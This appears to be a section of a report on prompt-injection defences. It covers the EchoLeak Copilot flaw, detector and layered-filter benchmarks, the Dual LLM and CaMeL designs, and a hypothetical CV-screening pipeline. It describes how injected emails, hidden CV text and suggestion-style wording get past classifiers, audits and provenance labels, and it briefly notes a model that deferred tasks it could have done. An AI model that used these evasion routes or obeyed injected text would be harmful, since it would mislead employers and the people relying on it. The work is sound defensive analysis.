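- An input classifier tested whether incoming text looked like an attempt at prompt injection.
- An output filter tested whether Copilot's answer contained external links, and removed those it found.
- A content security policy, which is a set of rules for the browser, tested whether the page was loading material from an approved domain.

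Each of the three layers ran a sensible test, but none tested whether an outsider's email had caused the answer to include internal information. An email can affect an answer without resembling a known attack, and an approved domain is only evidence of where a request goes, not what it contains. Since the layers worked on different evidence, the failure came from this shared gap in what they checked for, not from several models making the same mistake.

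Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month, before Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists no known exploitation. EchoLeak is therefore not evidence that criminals used the method, but it is good evidence that layered checks in a widely used product can fail together.

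Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman the basic fault is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Aim sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in describing the problem as widespread. Still, his diagnosis matches how prompts combine instructions and documents, and the flaw was in a product whose developer had tried to prevent this kind of attack.

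Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear (Microsoft, 2025). The company classes this as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some cases. It calls detection with certainty "still an open research challenge" and says it doesn't rely on blocking every injection.

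Microsoft has also developed a detector called TaskTracker, which examines the main model's internal activity, rather than its input or output text, as it processes a document. Such a detector might catch some injections that a checker reading the summary would miss because they leave no trace in the output. It would have less evidence of an attack if a CV contained a false claim but no instruction, because the model would still be doing its normal task.

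### What checking does catch

Checks are much more useful against explicit commands. The Brazilian court's tool found a hidden instruction in a petition before it could influence the court's processing, and a checker in the hiring pipeline could stop a summary that repeated the candidate's line. A test that takes little effort to run and catches the crudest attacks is worth having, because most of the hidden prompts in Lin's collection of preprints were blunt.

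Detectors trained to spot injections can do well on familiar kinds. Rai's model caught 99.4% of the malicious examples in its main test and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. A keyword filter caught 68.8% and wrongly flagged 12.9%. An earlier version of Prompt Guard caught 90.0% but wrongly flagged 69.0% of the safe examples, often mistaking ordinary instructional text, such as documentation, for an attack. At that rate, an employer with 9,900 honest CVs would get more than 6,800 false alarms.

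One reason for the improvement is that the new detector receives the user's question along with the document. An instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article. Rai used a language model to write 120 pairs of examples, each placing the same sentence in a harmless setting and a malicious one. The trained detector classified both examples correctly in 75.0% of pairs, compared with 17.5% for the keyword filter and 54.2% for the best of the other published detectors. In the main test, however, removing the question only lowered the detection rate from 99.4% to 98.7% and raised the false alarm rate from 2.6% to 3.8%.

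These figures come from favourable conditions. A language model generated both the training and the test examples, and the same attack templates appear in both. A second, larger model labelled the examples independently, and the main test left out cases where the two models disagreed. Those disagreements affected about half of the paired examples, so the correct answers there are uncertain. The test shows that a small detector can learn to recognise a known family of attacks while adding 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request, but error rates on real CVs could be quite different.

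*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results for output checks. The framework protected a customer-service chatbot with a screen for user messages, a layer that labelled the source of each text and scanned retrieved documents, and an audit of each answer. The audit blocked answers that revealed the operator's instructions, contained harmful material or included phrases typical of a successful attack. It also looked for answers that departed from the chatbot's normal manner.

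| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests wrongly blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Message screen alone | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Labels and document scan alone | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output audit alone | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The output audit was the most effective single layer, but the researchers' measure of attack success favours it. They counted an attack as a leak if the answer's similarity to the operator's instructions was at least 0.85, and the audit blocked answers at the same threshold. They also used Llama Guard 2 both to classify answers as harmful and to block them in the audit. For two of the three kinds of attack, the audit therefore checked for almost exactly what the researchers counted as a successful attack. The 38.6% probably understates how many harmful answers would get through if a different judge assessed them.

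The combined result is better evidence for using several checks. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but in their own figures the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is only 60.1. A fairer test is to assume that each layer stops the same proportion of attacks with or without the others. In that case 17.3% of attacks would succeed, but only 11.3% did. Unlike the models that gave the same wrong answers to legal questions, these layers seem to have missed different attacks, probably because they inspected different things: the user's message, the retrieved documents and the chatbot's answer.

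A hiring system would benefit less from the same arrangement. Applicants don't type messages to the model, so the first layer would have nothing to screen. The output audit looks for answers that a customer-service chatbot should never give, but an employer wants a summary to praise a candidate when the praise is true. The test also included only 284 attacks on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which newer models have replaced.

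The researchers examined 32 attacks that got past all three layers. Twelve used wording that the message screen didn't recognise, seven changed the chatbot's manner too little to trigger the audit, and five were spread over several messages. The other eight came from retrieved documents that contained a suggestion instead of an order, such as a help article with a closing remark about how to respond. The document scan searched for explicit commands, so it let them through. A remark in a CV about how to interpret the candidate's short career could get past the same kind of scan.

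## Pipeline designs that limit what a document can change

A designer can limit what any document can change instead of relying on a scan like the one those eight documents got past. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state as a principle for agents that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They assume the text may fool the model and design the rest of the system so that this does little damage.

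### Keeping only the visible text

Before any model reads the CV, the employer can use software that renders each page as a document viewer would and passes on only the visible words. The software discards all hidden words, so it doesn't need to detect which ones are an attack.

Filtering out text that human readers can't see would remove the hidden skills lists in hireEZ's CVs and the white text in Lin's preprints. It would also have stopped all 63 successful injections in Verma and Yadav's test, which came from parts of a web page that visitors don't see. It would not stop persuasive product listings or false entries in a security log, where the injected text is visible.

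An employer can keep OCR errors out of honest CVs by using OCR only to decide which of the file's words are visible, then passing on the original characters.

### Marking text as data

The software can also put markers around the CV and tell the model that everything between them is data. David C cites Microsoft research in which this made injection harder, and says that even simple XML tags can help. Roy and colleagues tested the marking on CVs and found that, in the best case, it nearly stopped injected instructions from working, but one model kept following them.

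Markers only work if the model acts on them, so developers also train models to rank text by its source. Ahmed and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with the "instruction hierarchy", in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and outside text ranks lowest. Training on examples of conflicting instructions made models more resistant to prompt injection. A related method, StruQ, uses special tokens to separate instructions from data, but it may not work on a model that hasn't been trained with them.

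Marking is cheap and worth doing, though it doesn't help against false qualifications.

### Whether better training could be enough

Some people expect training to make elaborate designs unnecessary, and there is some evidence for this. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no added defence resisted every attack in a selection of older test cases. If models keep improving, an employer could rely on a well-trained model with marked text and keep its free-text summaries. Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", often hears a version of this argument, which is that no security measure is perfect, so one that works 99% of the time is worth having.

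Willison disagrees. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can fix it. A 99% defence leaves a gap that attackers can search for. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 different wordings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Whether 99% is enough depends on how much harm a failure does and how many attempts an attacker gets. An applicant usually submits one CV per job, and a single undeserved interview does limited harm. An agent that can make payments may face thousands of attempts, and any that succeeds could be expensive. Applicants can also copy wording that works, as researchers apparently did in the preprints Lin studied.

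A defense's success on old tests is also weak evidence that it will resist new attacks. In new cases generated for *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against both the undefended model and SecAlign 70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the training. The two models may also differ in other ways.

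A model can appear secure because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of visual rendering as a defence, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the model often put off financial tasks as incompletely specified. To test its resistance properly, the researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act.

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. To explain why, he compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and expects marking and training only to make attacks harder. He concludes that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks,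 and consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

His argument is about current models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support it with a comparison to image recognition, where researchers have spent more than a decade studying inputs designed to fool models and still haven't solved the problem. Neither argument rules out a future model that keeps instructions and data apart, but an employer building a system now can't count on one.

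David C therefore recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an applicant may say which jobs they have held but may not set their own score or comment on other candidates, so the model that reads a CV should only be able to report what the CV claims.

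### Returning only fixed fields

A pipeline can enforce that rule by having the reading model fill in a form. Suppose the form has four fields: years of experience from 0 to 40, one of five levels of education, one of 50 job titles, and yes or no for a required certificate. The number of possible answers is:

41 × 5 × 50 × 2 = 20,500

None of the 20,500 permitted answers contains a sentence. Ordinary code rejects any other answer, so neither an instruction from the CV nor a phrase such as "outstanding match" can reach a later model.

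The protection depends on how strict the fields are. If a "job title" field accepts any text, an applicant can put an instruction in it. Restricting the field to a list of job titles avoids this. Where a list is impractical, a length limit helps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a 30-character limit for function names that a coding agent takes from outside documentation.

In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a CV-screening assistant in which a separate model reads each CV and returns fixed fields or a score. If one model read all the CVs together, an applicant could tell it to ignore everyone who had worked for a certain company. With separate readers, an injected line can affect only its own candidate's result. They acknowledge that the line could still make the reader overstate that candidate's years of experience.

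### Separating planning from reading

Fixed fields suit questions the employer knows in advance, but an assistant that answers email also needs names, addresses and whole paragraphs. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way for a model to handle such text without receiving it as input.

His pattern uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $VAR2. To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the message, pass it to the quarantined model for a summary, and display $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the name, so an instruction in the email or the summary never reaches the model that can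 use tools.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the pattern mathematically. An injection can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can change the content that a planned call sends. In one example, the injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the planned call then sends.

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the weakness with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes. In the two-model pattern, a line planted in those notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the document would go to the attacker even though the plan hadn't changed.

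In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and who may read it. Any value derived from the notes, including the address, inherits the notes' labels. Before sending the document, the software checks the address against a policy, such as allowing only trusted recipients. If the address fails, the software blocks the step or asks the user whether to proceed. Ordinary code enforces these labels, so they don't depend on a model following them, as a marker in a prompt does.

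### How well CaMeL works

The CaMeL paper says the approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Later tests support much of the security claim but show that the approach leaves many tasks unfinished.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran it on the banking tasks with its policy checks on. *The Devil is in the Context* tested it on the newly generated cases.

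| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, whole benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | None in completed runs | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| The Devil is in the Context, new cases | 2.5% | 27.5% |

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policy checks off, which roughly doubled the share of tasks completed. Most attacks still failed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never include. In the other 47, the planned actions could have been enough to carry out the attack, but with one model 138 of 141 attempts still failed. Separating planning from reading therefore seems to provide most of the protection in this test, while the policy checks stop the last few attacks but also prevent many tasks from being completed.

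The checks block so many tasks because ordinary work often depends on outside information, such as the amount on a bill. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can approve specific uses of untrusted values when it writes its plan, before it reads any outside text. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts.

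In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked. CaMeL's developers reported a successful attack of the same kind in their evaluation and consider it outside the system's scope. Garby and colleagues report that several independent systems fail in similar cases, and they interpret this as a limit on what tracking sources can achieve. The fake payment request resembles an invented certificate because the document is the proper source for the information, but the information is false.

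Other 2026 work disputes whether CaMeL's security is worth the loss in task completion. SecureClaw's system completed 59 of the 97 tasks with few successful attacks. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, the detector PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through but preserved 90% of task completion. An organisation could reasonably prefer that trade-off for low-risk work, though in hireEZ's CVs PromptArmor found only seven of 100 injections, most of which weren't instructions. The loss may also shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, the strongest models generally lost the least.

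CaMeL's guarantees have gaps too. Garby and colleagues showed that a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, because CaMeL labels a value as secret when the program changes it. For example, a program might start with a public value that means "this customer is rich" and erase it only if the balance is low. Otherwise, the value stays public and reveals that the balance is high. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the system trusts the user's original request, which may contain text pasted from elsewhere, and that an attacker can still manipulate the output.

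Some tasks don't fit this approach, because a model can't plan in advance if untrusted text determines the steps (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). Garby and colleagues included such a task in their test, telling the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL wrote a program that used the file's text to select which tools to call, and two attacks succeeded that the two-model design would normally have stopped.

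### The hiring pipeline rebuilt

Hiring is easier to plan than general office work because every CV goes through the same steps. The hypothetical employer could rebuild its pipeline as follows.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The job description | A form and a scoring rule |
| Cleaning | 200 CV files | The visible text of each CV |
| Reading | One CV at a time, marked as data | A completed form, with the position of the passage behind each field |
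| Validation | The form and the visible text | The form, or a warning for a recruiter |
| Scoring | 200 forms | A score from 0 to 10 for each candidate |
| Verification | The candidates chosen for interview | Confirmed or rejected qualifications |

The employer finishes planning before any model reads a CV. After that, only the reading stage needs a language model, and that model has no tools. Ordinary software or people handle the other stages. The design has no retriever because code can easily compare 200 forms, so adding keywords no longer helps a CV get through. The system makes 200 model calls, compared with 60 in the original design (20 each for summarising, scoring and checking). Willison notes that a quarantined model can be smaller and run locally, which would lower the cost and keep applicants' data in-house.

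Suppose the scoring rule gives half a point for each year of experience up to eight, three points for a relevant job title, and three for a required certificate:

score = 0.5 × min(years, 8) + 3 × title + 3 × certificate

Title and certificate are each 1 if the candidate has them and 0 otherwise. The candidate with three years' experience has a relevant title but no certificate, so the correct score is 4.5.

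Cleaning removes the line asking for a favourable assessment if it is hidden, and if it is visible, the reading model may treat it as data and not follow it. If the model follows it anyway, it can't write praise or choose a score, but it could give the candidate's starting year as 2018 instead of 2023. That would raise their experience from three years to eight and their score to 7. The validation software looks for 2018 in the passage the model cited and sends the form to a recruiter if the year isn't there. The model could still cite a passage containing an unrelated 2018, such as the year of a degree, so a recruiter should compare the passage with the field before inviting the candidate.

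Now suppose the candidate invents the certificate and lists it in ordinary black type.

| Stage | Instruction to rate the candidate highly | Invented certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Removes it if hidden | Leaves it, because it is visible |
| Reading | May ignore it, or may fill in a field wrongly | Records the certificate correctly |
| Validation | Catches some wrong fields | Finds the certificate in the CV |
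| Scoring | Receives no words from the CV | Adds three points |
| Verification | Can expose false experience | The issuer has no record of it |

The false certificate raises the score from 4.5 to 7.5, although every automated stage works as designed. Provenance can't show that the certificate is false, so the employer has to ask the issuing organisation. If the employer interviews five people, it needs to check five candidates' qualifications instead of 200.

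### What the form leaves out

The original summariser could mention that a candidate had taught themselves to program or had spent four years caring for a parent, but the form has no field for either. A candidate who did the right work under an unusual title could lose three points. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see the same drawback in a product recommender that sorts reviews into fixed categories, because someone has to think of the relevant categories first.

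The form could include an "other evidence" field that stores only the position of a passage. The software would show the original words to a recruiter without passing them to another model, much as Willison's controller displays $VAR2. The recruiter could give credit for an unusual career, but exaggeration could also persuade them, as with any CV.

An employer that wants written summaries can have a model write a template from the job description before it reads any CVs, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. The template might say that one candidate has some number of years more experience than the next, and code would fill in the number from the forms. This keeps injected praise out of the summary, but the summary also can't mention anything the template doesn't cover.

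### People and repeated scoring

Human review works best when reviewers have a few specific things to check. Willison expects users who must approve every action to start clicking "OK" automatically, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers will approve unsafe actions. Neither source measures how often this happens, but the hundreds of ICML reviewers who left injected phrases in their reports show that people do miss them. A recruiter who sees "certificate: yes" beside the relevant line of the CV has a much clearer task than one asked to approve a full-page summary.

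An employer that keeps a free-text scorer can test a suspicious passage by scoring the CV several times with it and several times without it. Repeating the runs separates the passage's effect from the model's normal variation. If five runs with the passage give scores of 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9, and five without it give 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5, the passage is almost certainly raising the score. Scoring every CV this way would be expensive, but software could limit the test to the small share with hidden text.

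Baxi and colleagues used this kind of comparison to measure the effect of injected sentences, but did not test it as a safeguard in a working system. The comparison also requires someone to identify the passage first. A difference in scores doesn't prove dishonesty, because removing an honest candidate's list of skills would also lower the score. A recruiter still has to read the passage and decide whether it is evidence, an instruction or a claim that needs checking.
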